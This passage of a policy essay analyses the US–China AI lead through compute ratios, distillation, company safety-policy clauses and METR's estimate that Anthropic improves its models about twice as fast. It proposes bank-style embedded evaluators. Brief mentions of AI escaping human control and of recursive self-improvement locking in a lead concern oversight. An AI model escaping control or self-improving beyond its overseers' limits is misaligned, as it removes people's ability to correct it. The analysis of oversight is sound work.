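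If followers advance mainly by copying the leader, the lead in months depends more on how long copying takes than on how fast the leader moves, so an American slowdown would shorten the lead less than it would if followers advanced on their own.

Supporters of the race can reply that better security is the right response to a leak, whatever the pace of research. They can also point to technologies in which a lead has lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that make the most advanced chips. In both, the advantage depends on factories, capital and practical skill that outsiders cannot easily copy. Arbel and Tokson think AI is different because its advances spread through papers, public access to models and the hiring of researchers. Ideas do spread in these ways, but the American advantage also depends on chips, which are much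 harder to copy. Their argument is therefore stronger against racing to discover new methods than against preserving an advantage in computing power.

Arbel and Tokson expect a first mover in the commercial market to keep little of its advantage. Customers can switch between AI models to save money or time, whereas a social network is hard to leave because it becomes more useful as more people join. Arbel and Tokson admit there are good arguments on both sides about whether any company will find a lasting advantage.

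Their most important exception is recursive self-improvement, since a system that improved itself could extend its lead with every round. They doubt that this would last, because technologies usually bring diminishing returns and hardware and electricity would limit the pace. They say followers that started the same process would soon catch up unless the returns were exponential. If the returns were exponential and equally fast for everyone, a follower that started six months late would stay six months behind while the gap in capability widened. A cap on the rate of improvement for both leader and follower would narrow that gap.

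Arbel and Tokson also worry that talk of a race creates one, because each country sees the other's investment as hostile. Chinese announcements contribute to this as well as American rhetoric. Roussel and colleagues note that the head of Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

### A lead in what?

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei predicts grave danger from a Chinese lead without saying what China would lead in, by how much or for how long. A country can be ahead in model tests, cyberattack, cyberdefence, robotics, manufacturing or the everyday use of AI without being ahead in all of them. A company may also release the best model in September and lose first place in October.

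Bauschard would replace the general claim with questions about particular capabilities: whether an advantage helps attackers or defenders, whether it works outside a test, whether its owner can use it on a large scale, and whether it would survive the other side's countermeasures. He gives the example of a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure while American systems could neither detect the attack nor recover from it. That gap would be dangerous even if an American model ranked first in every general comparison.

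General capability is still reasonable to measure, because one model can improve many kinds of work at once. But skill at AI research matters most for a speed limit, since a country that leads in it can use it to get ahead elsewhere. A lead in months on general tests is only a rough measure of that skill. A Chinese model could be six months behind overall but more or less than that in its ability to design its successor.

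Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that it would obey the Chinese state. The passage Bauschard quotes does not support this, because Amodei says in it that Chinese projects would run the same risks of misalignment, and that China could dominate democracies militarily if it avoided them. A stronger objection is that a large American lead could convince leaders in Beijing that they were running out of time, and lead them to act against Taiwan or American AI projects while they still could. The usual reply is that a lead deters such action, but a lead of unknown size in an undefined capability is a poor deterrent.

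### What competition does to company rules

The prediction that competition weakens caution does not depend on superintelligence, and it can be tested against the companies' safety policies. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wrote in the RAND collection that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies in 2025 that would allow them to relax their safeguards if others did so. He also wrote that outside testing before a release by then took days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. Better testing procedures explained some of the difference, but Brundage thought they could not explain all of it, because companies kept releasing models with faults they could have found and fixed.

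OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the clearest of these clauses. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks really have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective, which presumably means more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. Rodriguez, a presenter of the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarizes it as saying that if someone else cuts corners, OpenAI might have to as well, which captures the incentive but omits all four conditions.

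The clause may have changed since then. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), after the attack on Hugging Face and signs that its next model might have reached a critical level of cybersecurity skill.

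Anthropic went further than adding an exception. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

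These rules are good evidence that companies think they can be cautious only when rivals are equally careful or far behind, but weaker evidence that competition always overrides caution. OpenAI paused its largest training run for several weeks in the summer to tighten security, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November. But Rodriguez says that after OpenAI's pause, outside testers told the company they could not tell whether the new model was safe, and it released the model anyway.

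Supporters of the lead can also cite Anthropic's rule, since a company that is well ahead would have more freedom to pause. But both companies' conditions cover American rivals as well as foreign ones, so a federal rule that bound every American developer would relieve much of the pressure not to pause.

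## How large the lead is and how much of it is copied

An analyst can measure the lead in months by taking the best Chinese model on a given day and finding how long it has been since the best American model was no better. Epoch AI did this for each day from 2023 to December 2025 using its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and it counted scores within a point of each other as equal. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and by four months at the narrowest. The gap was widest in May 2024, at 14 months, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023. At the end of the comparison, the gap was eight months, because no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3 of April 2025.

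### Gaps measured in 2026

The measured lead depends on which date the analyst counts from, because companies release models at intervals and the best score stays flat in between. On 7 April 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.1, which scored 149.9 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier, had scored 150, but no American model was clearly better than that until Google's Gemini 3 Pro in mid-November. Epoch's method counts from November, which puts GLM-5.1 less than five months behind, while counting from the release of GPT-5 would put it eight months behind. In either case the gap grows daily until a better Chinese model appears.

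Epoch also compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. In May 2026 it found that the best open models had been four months and eight points behind since January. It had put the gap at three months for January 2023 to October 2025. These figures roughly measure China's position, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. But the open group also includes American and European models, and it leaves out closed Chinese ones such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

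The UK government's AI Security Institute compared models on cyber tasks only. According to NDTV, it found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. This measure is a better guide than the general average to how long software companies have to fix flaws in their products before a Chinese model can find them.

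In July 2026, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations put China six to eight months behind the United States (Froman and McGuire, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*). That month the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and claimed that it was comparable to the best American models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was then seven days old and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was 37 days old, so the claim, taken at face value, implied a lead of weeks. Both scaling01 and McGuire reject that reading. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to the Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026).

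By November the gap seemed to be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Some of that difference comes from new tests on which Chinese models do worse. The article cites an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests the gap could reach nine months as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and find American models harder to copy.

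### Finished models and released models

All these estimates date a model from its public release, although a company may have finished it and begun using it much earlier. If American companies hold finished models longer than Chinese companies do, the lead between finished models is longer than the measured lead by that difference. ChinaTalk believes this is the case, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It adds two months to account for this, which would raise Epoch's average lead from seven months to nine.

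The two months are one analyst's judgement, which outsiders cannot easily check. But the direction of the correction matters for self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model to develop its successor, and a measure based on releases leaves out that model.

### What the compute advantage predicts

A lead in models is different from a lead in compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but that the United States would still have far more and better chips. The prediction about chips proved more accurate than the one about models.

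Estimates of the compute advantage vary widely, partly because they count different things. IFP puts the American advantage in producing AI computing power at 50 to 100 times. But Chinese companies also buy, smuggle and rent American chips, and IFP estimates that this reduces the advantage in usable compute to about ten times. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American labs had between ten and a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

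IFP has also estimated the lead in months from a compute ratio, as ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* both describe. IFP estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs, reduces that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months match the gap that 80,000 Hours gives from test results.

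One way to understand the conversion is that any given capability becomes cheaper to reach. Labs acquire more compute every year, and better methods get more out of it. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute can match one of the leader's models once these two trends have together made up a factor of 16. For that to take 13 months, they must multiply a lab's effective compute, meaning its compute adjusted for better methods, about 13-fold a year. If the trends are steady, every doubling of the ratio adds the same amount to the lead. A ratio of 16 is four doublings, so each is worth a quarter of 13 months, and for a ratio *R* the expected lead in months is

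*L* = 3.25 × log₂ *R*.

80,000 Hours says distillation helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips, which agrees with this formula. Four times as many chips would cut the ratio from 16 to 4 and the lead from 13 months to 6.5.

The formula assumes that compute grows equally fast on both sides, that both devote similar shares of it to building models, and that good methods reach both at about the same time. It also fits other estimates poorly. IFP's August report gave a compute advantage of ten times and a lead of about eight months, plus about seven more if the United States could counter distillation (the seven months come from an unnamed industry source). That makes 15 months without distillation, two more than the other estimate gives for a much larger compute advantage. Each doubling of compute would then add 4.5 months to the lead. An older estimate, AI Futures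 Project's *Why America Wins*, gives the United States five times the compute but expects a lead of only three to six months, while the formula would predict 7.5 before subtracting anything for distillation. *Why America Wins* explains its estimate partly by noting that both countries' chips are spread over many companies and over uses other than AI. A national total is therefore a poor guide to how much compute the best-equipped company can put into one model.

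The estimates support the claim that compute gives America a lead of many months, but they are too inconsistent to establish a figure of 13 months.

### How much distillation recovers

Distillation is an ordinary technique that developers use to make small versions of their own large models, and some companies sell tools for it, as the think tank CNAS (2026) points out. The dispute is about companies distilling a competitor's model against its terms of service. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April, the policy researcher Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to distill Claude. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected over 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Alibaba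 accounted for 151 million of the exchanges that Anthropic reported and concentrated on software engineering and long tasks, according to ChinaTalk.

American companies now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, the Hindustan Times reports. This shift has made copying more valuable, because a company that copies a solution found this way does not have to repeat the failed attempts behind it.

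To estimate how many months this saves, IFP relied on the little experimental evidence available, including DeepSeek's tests with its reasoning model R1. The Hindustan Times describes one such experiment, in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. That is a large gain from little data, but it is uncertain how much of it would carry over to copying Claude. DeepSeek could see all of its own model's reasoning, whereas American companies now hide much of theirs. The small model also started far behind the one it copied, so it had a lot to learn. Chinese frontier models are closer to the American ones, and the newspaper notes that matching them takes far more data. However, IFP points out that the smaller a model is relative to the one it copies, the less it can benefit, so large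 Chinese models might gain more than the small one did.

A second difficulty is that Chinese efficiency could also explain the missing months. If Chinese labs get twice as much from each chip, the effective ratio is 8, the formula predicts a lead of about 10 months, and distillation only has to account for about three missing months. Chinese labs do lead the world in research on making models efficient, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, which cites DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention technique. ChinaTalk finds the efficiency explanation unconvincing. Following an argument by Epoch's Anson Ho, it sees little reason for labs with less compute to discover better methods faster, since American labs can run more experiments. Chinese discoveries also spread to American companies, and American discoveries outnumber Chinese ones. A lasting twofold advantage is therefore unlikely,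 though a smaller one could still reduce the distillation estimate by a month or two.

The AI researcher Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, doubts that copying matters so much. He agrees that outputs from frontier models give a new model a very good start in reasoning, but he thinks they are far from the main driver of Chinese progress and that losing them would not massively hamper Chinese labs. He adds that Western labs do something similar when they pay experts in fields such as medicine and mathematics to write down how they solve problems. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, expects the benefit to be uneven. Distillation aimed at one skill can help a great deal, but most distillation consists of cleaning and rewriting existing data, which any of several models can do.

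ChinaTalk, however, argues that 6.5 months slightly understates China's gain, because distillation is only one part of drafting, the whole set of advantages that come from following. American labs pay high prices for new datasets and for reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Suppliers often sell the same material to others months later for much less. Including theft and leaked ideas, ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States. That estimate is hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's own correction for unreleased models. If the true lead is already nine months, drafting accounts for only four or five of the 13 or 14, which is less than the 6.5 it considers too low.

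The estimates are also not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Saif Khan, who told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation, co-wrote IFP's August report. Better evidence may come from the defences against distillation that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in the autumn. If copying shortens the gap by six months and the defences work, the gap should widen by several months over the next few Chinese releases. But renting American chips became harder at about the same time, so either change could explain a wider gap.

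### A lead in time and a lead in capability

A lead of seven months can mean a small difference in ability or an enormous one, depending on how fast the leader is moving. Let *A*(*t*) be the leader's capability at time *t*, and suppose the follower goes through the same stages *L* months later. The follower's capability is then *A*(*t* − *L*), and the gap in capability is

*G*(*t*) = *A*(*t*) − *A*(*t* − *L*).

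If the follower stays *L* months behind and the leader gains a steady *g* points a month, the gap is always *gL* points. If the leader is accelerating, it has made more progress in the latest *L* months than in the *L* months before, so the gap widens even though the lag is still *L* months. The gap keeps widening as long as the leader's current pace exceeds its pace *L* months ago.

Software engineering provides a rough scale. Researchers measure a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it can usually complete, and scaling01 puts the doubling time at about four months. For a lead that stays at seven months, this is what a faster doubling would do once it had lasted at least that long:

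| Doubling time | Doublings in seven months | Leader's tasks compared with follower's |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | 1.75 | 3.4 times as long |
| Two months | 3.5 | 11 times as long |
| One month | 7 | 128 times as long |

These ratios explain how two people can agree that China is seven months behind but disagree about whether that is a narrow lead, though the ratios don't measure military or economic power.

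### Whether self-improvement would lock in the lead

Anthropic has argued that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped China from evading export controls and distilling American models. The company expects a "period of great acceleration" as developers increasingly use AI to train new AI, so it considers action more urgent. A stronger claim is that whoever automates AI research first will stay ahead for good.

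The stronger version does not follow from the equation for *G*, because acceleration alone leaves *L* unchanged. The leader would stay ahead for good only if it used its advantage to disable or subdue the follower, as Arbel and Tokson argue, or if the follower moved along the path more slowly. If the follower moves at a fraction *r* of the leader's pace, the lag after *t* months is *L* + (1 − *r*)*t*. At three-quarters of the leader's pace, a seven-month lag grows to ten months after a year.

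Automated researchers and their experiments both need chips, so a country with a sixteenth of the compute could run far fewer of both. This is a good reason to expect the follower to progress more slowly, and it supports Anthropic's more limited claim, which depends on keeping compute and model outputs away from China.

IFP's way of calculating the lead gives a different result. Its 13 months are the time a follower needs to make up a 16-fold shortage of compute through growth and better methods. If automated research doubled the pace of that improvement for both countries, the lead would halve to 6.5 months, though the gap in effective compute would still be 16-fold. The right calculation depends on whether the follower gets the faster methods at the same time as the leader, by discovering or copying them, or only once its own models are good enough to automate research.

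Parker Whitfill, who studies the economics of AI, questions whether the leader could keep the benefits to itself. If OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8, a follower that gets hold of GPT-8 can use it to train GPT-9 and take the lead without paying for the steps in between. OpenAI would have to prevent GPT-8 from helping competitors, and Whitfill has not seen anyone explain a legal or technical way to do that.

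A developer could avoid the problem by keeping its best model internal and selling a weaker one, or by limiting how much outsiders may use it. It would lose revenue, and it would still have to guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the network. IFP believes that well-resourced states can already steal these. A follower with stolen weights would catch up at once, but with less compute it would probably fall behind again. Copying a model's outputs helps less, because the copy is usually worse than the original. According to AI Under Heaven's account of Chinese press reports, ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming banned his AI lab from distilling other companies' models partly because distillation could keep closing the gap but would hardly ever let ByteDance overtake. Whitfill's scenario is therefore most plausible after a theft, or if the leader sells full access to a model that can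 do AI research. The second condition is already partly met, since ChinaTalk finds that Chinese labs have copied most in coding, the skill that automated AI research depends on most.

Nobody has settled how long a lead the United States would need before it felt able to slow down. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people in Washington who wanted a longer lead first had no clear answer when asked. Qian infers from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", and lists recursive self-improvement among the ways to extend the lead, although it would not necessarily lengthen the lead at all.

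## Measuring self-improvement from inside a company: METR at Anthropic

A law that limits how fast AI may improve itself needs a way to measure that speed. Outsiders can test a company's released models, but most of the relevant evidence, including the scores of unreleased models, stays inside the company. From August to October 2026, METR, one of the two nonprofits that investigated the Hugging Face attack, examined some of that evidence at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

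### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff did the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a longer list of evidence from METR, which includes spending on agents over time, the efficiency of successive training methods, staff surveys and documents about research that AI did on its own. Anthropic ruled some topics out of the interviews and withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's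 internal systems and unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), so it relied heavily on data Anthropic had gathered.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

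METR's overall conclusion is more cautious. It judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. A well-specified task has clear instructions and a result that a grader can check. Most of the METR staff on the project shared this view, though disagreements remained, and they were less sure how far the finding extends to broader and vaguer work.

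The estimate depends heavily on the method. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make them a poor comparison.

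An even more important difference is that METR's data included three unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, these were code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and their training finished between July and October. Anthropic had estimated 1.7 in the technical document that accompanied its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

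Zvi thinks one could still argue from the public models alone that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then carried on at its old pace, but that the internal models rule this out. In the LessWrong post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) fitted METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, and found that this also matched the data quite well. A forum post based on a published graph cannot settle the matter, but the choice of fit affects any forecast because, unlike a one-time jump, a steeper slope keeps adding to capability.

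METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration and that other causes played a large part in late 2025. The public cannot check the 80% estimate because Anthropic removed METR's reasons for it from the published version. The models mostly help human researchers, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

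### Anthropic's estimate and METR's

In a public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version, which METR read, was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In September, the technical document for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

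These estimates concern much the same thing, the pace of improvement compared with an earlier pace, but Anthropic was also applying a test from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

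METR's figure of 1.9 is not enough to tell whether Anthropic has passed that test. METR compared recent progress with the average over a particular period, and a comparison with the fastest sustained period could give a lower figure. Some of the speed-up may also have causes other than AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the speed-up from AI alone is about 1.7. But the policy counts progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed, which would tend to raise the figure.

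Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Based on the public report, she thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

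A legal limit of "twice the former pace" would have the same problem. With a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, a regulator could not prove whether Anthropic had kept to the limit. The law would have to specify in advance the tests, the baseline period, the treatment of unreleased models and the statistical method, and even then a trend takes months to show in the scores. Better tests could narrow the range, but they are becoming harder to develop. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded from METR's evaluations of public models that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

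### Why a share of the work is not a speed

Companies more often publish figures about how much of the work AI does. Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's merged code. This share measures how people and AI divide the work, not how quickly the work produces better models. If Claude wrote all the code but every project had to wait a month for available chips, the share would be 100% and the pace might hardly change. The share also can't exceed 100%, so after reaching that point it couldn't reflect any further increase in pace.

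The eightfold increase in code per engineer measures a change in speed, but only the speed of producing code. According to Anthropic, code output stayed roughly constant through the company's first four years. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code itself instead of suggesting lines for an engineer to paste, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, started a discussion about what this implies for research speed. In one case raised there, a researcher spends half the time coding and half on other work, and every result needs a fixed amount of both. Even instant coding would only halve the time per result, so results and code could at most double. An eightfold increase in code therefore means that researchers are writing more code for each result. They may be testing many more ideas while finding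 good ones about as often as before.

Anthropic also rates whether Claude collaborates on the company's research tasks, leads them or completes them autonomously. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author writing on Noahpinion, reports that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks on Anthropic's graph and completed none autonomously. These ratings describe who directs a task. Claude could lead a task that still takes as long as it did before, or one that nobody would have done if it had required a person's time.

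OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September.

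OpenAI divides its evidence into inputs to research, the research process and the outputs. Spending on agents is an input, and success on a task measures part of the process. Only the outputs, which are improvements in the models, can show a rate of progress. Measures of inputs and process can still give an early warning, since agents may become able to do a type of work months before the improvement reaches a finished model. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track and publish such indicators.

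Staff impressions are the least reliable of these measures. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that gain. METR regarded the answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them little thought and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already found that the staff survey in an earlier risk report had too few participants and overly coarse questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

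### From faster progress to faster researchers

The research speed-up is how many times faster research goes with AI help than without it. It can be much larger than the speed-up in the models' progress, because researchers' work is only part of what makes a model better. Cotra estimates the difference in two steps.

Models improve through better methods and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three to double the total from two units to four, which is three times as much as before. If methods used to contribute twice as much as compute, they have to speed up by 2.5 times. Cotra allows for uncertainty about METR's estimate and AI's share of the credit, and uses a range of 2 to 3.

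Finding better methods takes experiments as well as people, so the second step is to work out how much faster the people must be. In a simple economic model in which labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(labour × compute for experiments).

With the same compute, discovering methods three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's estimated speedup of 2 to 3 times would therefore take 4 to 9 times as much labour. She raises the labour figure to about 10 times because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, leaving ones that take more work. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, since large teams lose time to coordination.

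The result is close to the 12 that Anthropic's employees reported, but this adds little support if the polls are as weak as METR thinks. The result also depends on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. A threefold increase in discoveries would require about five times the labour if labour accounted for 70% of the weight instead of half, and about 39 times if it accounted for 30%. Few outsiders know enough about how Anthropic uses its chips to choose between these weights.

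### When progress would sustain itself

A large research speed-up does not guarantee that progress will keep accelerating. That depends on a race between two effects of every gain in capability: better AI makes research faster, and the remaining problems are harder. Suppose that one step of progress makes research *u* times as fast and the next step *h* times as much work. With the same staff and chips, the next step then takes

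*h* / *u*

times as long as the last. If *u* is larger than *h*, every step is quicker than the one before. For example, if research becomes twice as fast and problems become 1.5 times as hard, a step of six months is followed by steps of 4.5 months, then 3.4, and so on. If research becomes only 1.2 times as fast, the next step takes 7.5 months.

In practice companies also hire people and buy chips. Before AI helped much, this growth was enough to offset the harder problems and keep progress roughly steady. But it can't fully support a much faster pace, because the company has less time to expand between steps, so AI has to provide the rest of the speedup.

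The strength of the feedback can be written as

*r* = log *u* / log *h*,

the share of the growing difficulty that AI offsets. At *r* = 1, progress sustains itself without any more staff or chips, and above 1 it runs away until something else stops it. Below 1, progress settles at a steady pace, faster than the pace without AI help by a factor of

1 / (1 − *r*).

(To see why, let *g* be the number of steps per year and *n* the yearly growth in staff and chips, expressed as a logarithm. Progress is steady when the growth in difficulty, *g* log *h*, equals the help from AI, *g* log *u*, plus *n*. That gives *g* = *n* / (log *h* − log *u*). Without AI help, *g* would be *n* / log *h*, and dividing one by the other gives the factor.)

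Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If strength means *r*, the current value is between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI should have made progress only about 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. METR's estimates imply a wider range:

| Speed-up in progress | Basis | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 0.09 |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers included | 0.29 |
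| 1.9 | METR's main estimate | 0.47 |
| 2.9 | Highest of METR's alternative analyses | 0.66 |

In METR's main estimate, the feedback is about half as strong as a runaway would require, though well above Naam's figure. The calculation assumes that AI caused all of the acceleration and that the faster pace has settled. *r* is lower if part of the acceleration was a single jump, as dprkay suggests, but it could be higher, even above 1, if progress is still speeding up. METR said it might be underestimating the acceleration, partly because there were signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

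Naam's case rests mainly on how often AI still fails at real research. In OpenAI's data for the first seven months of 2026, its models completed, without human help, 86% of research tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes. The longest tasks they could complete 80% of the time took a person roughly 15 minutes. Extrapolating from general test scores would have put that length at about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. Full automation would require models to string together many tasks that take weeks or months, and Naam thinks OpenAI is nowhere near that. Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the task length at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

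This is good evidence that OpenAI's models cannot yet run a research programme, but it doesn't refute METR's finding about Anthropic. A researcher who corrects an unreliable assistant every 15 minutes may still work several times faster than they would alone. The two companies may also differ, and Naam makes little use of Anthropic's data because Anthropic has published less detail than OpenAI.

Naam also distinguishes five types of self-improvement, which range from AI making human researchers more productive, through increasing autonomy, to a runaway towards superintelligence. (He recommends Tom Cunningham's guide to the many other uses of the term.) He expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive eventually but thinks that, without a major conceptual breakthrough, diminishing returns will prevent a runaway. Cotra expects researchers to keep getting faster as the models improve, and says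 that naively extrapolating this acceleration would predict superintelligence within a year. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in methods, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment, so it was not confident in that conclusion either.

The formula also shows why a limit could be useful well before a runaway. Progress at twice the old pace corresponds to *r* = 0.5. If better models raised *r* to 0.75, progress would be four times as fast as the old pace, and at 0.9 it would be ten times as fast. Because each equal increase in *r* adds more speed than the last, a regulator who waited for clear proof of acceleration might have little time left to respond. This is an argument for limiting something an inspector can check directly, such as how soon a company uses a new model in its research.

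### Evaluators on the model of bank supervisors

Under Amodei's proposal, embedded evaluators would check that companies obey the limit. American regulators station examiners at the largest banks year-round. The examiners are entitled to see the bank's records, and they report to the regulator, which can order the bank to change its conduct. Most of their findings remain confidential. An evaluator at an AI company could work the same way, following projects as they happen and telling the government about a breach without publishing the company's methods.

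METR's assessment gives some idea of what such an evaluator could see. To check a limit on the pace of progress, an evaluator would need the scores of unreleased models and preferably the right to test those models independently. METR had the scores but not unrestricted access to the models. To check a limit on the use of AI in research, an evaluator would need records of which model did which work. METR received figures for spending on agents and for the amount of code that research teams produced. These figures could reveal a sudden increase in either, but they would not necessarily show whether a banned model had helped design its successor, since an engineer may use the same model to fix both a customer's problem and training code.

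An outsider can also find differences between what a company believes and what it publishes. Only readers of Anthropic's private risk report could know that its central estimate was just under two and that the company thought it might have passed two. Zvi worries that a less conscientious developer could easily write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little. He points out that Anthropic already has one framework for complying with SB 53, a California AI law, and another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that it uses in practice. He supports requiring independent audits of these reports and thinks embedded evaluators could do some of the auditing.

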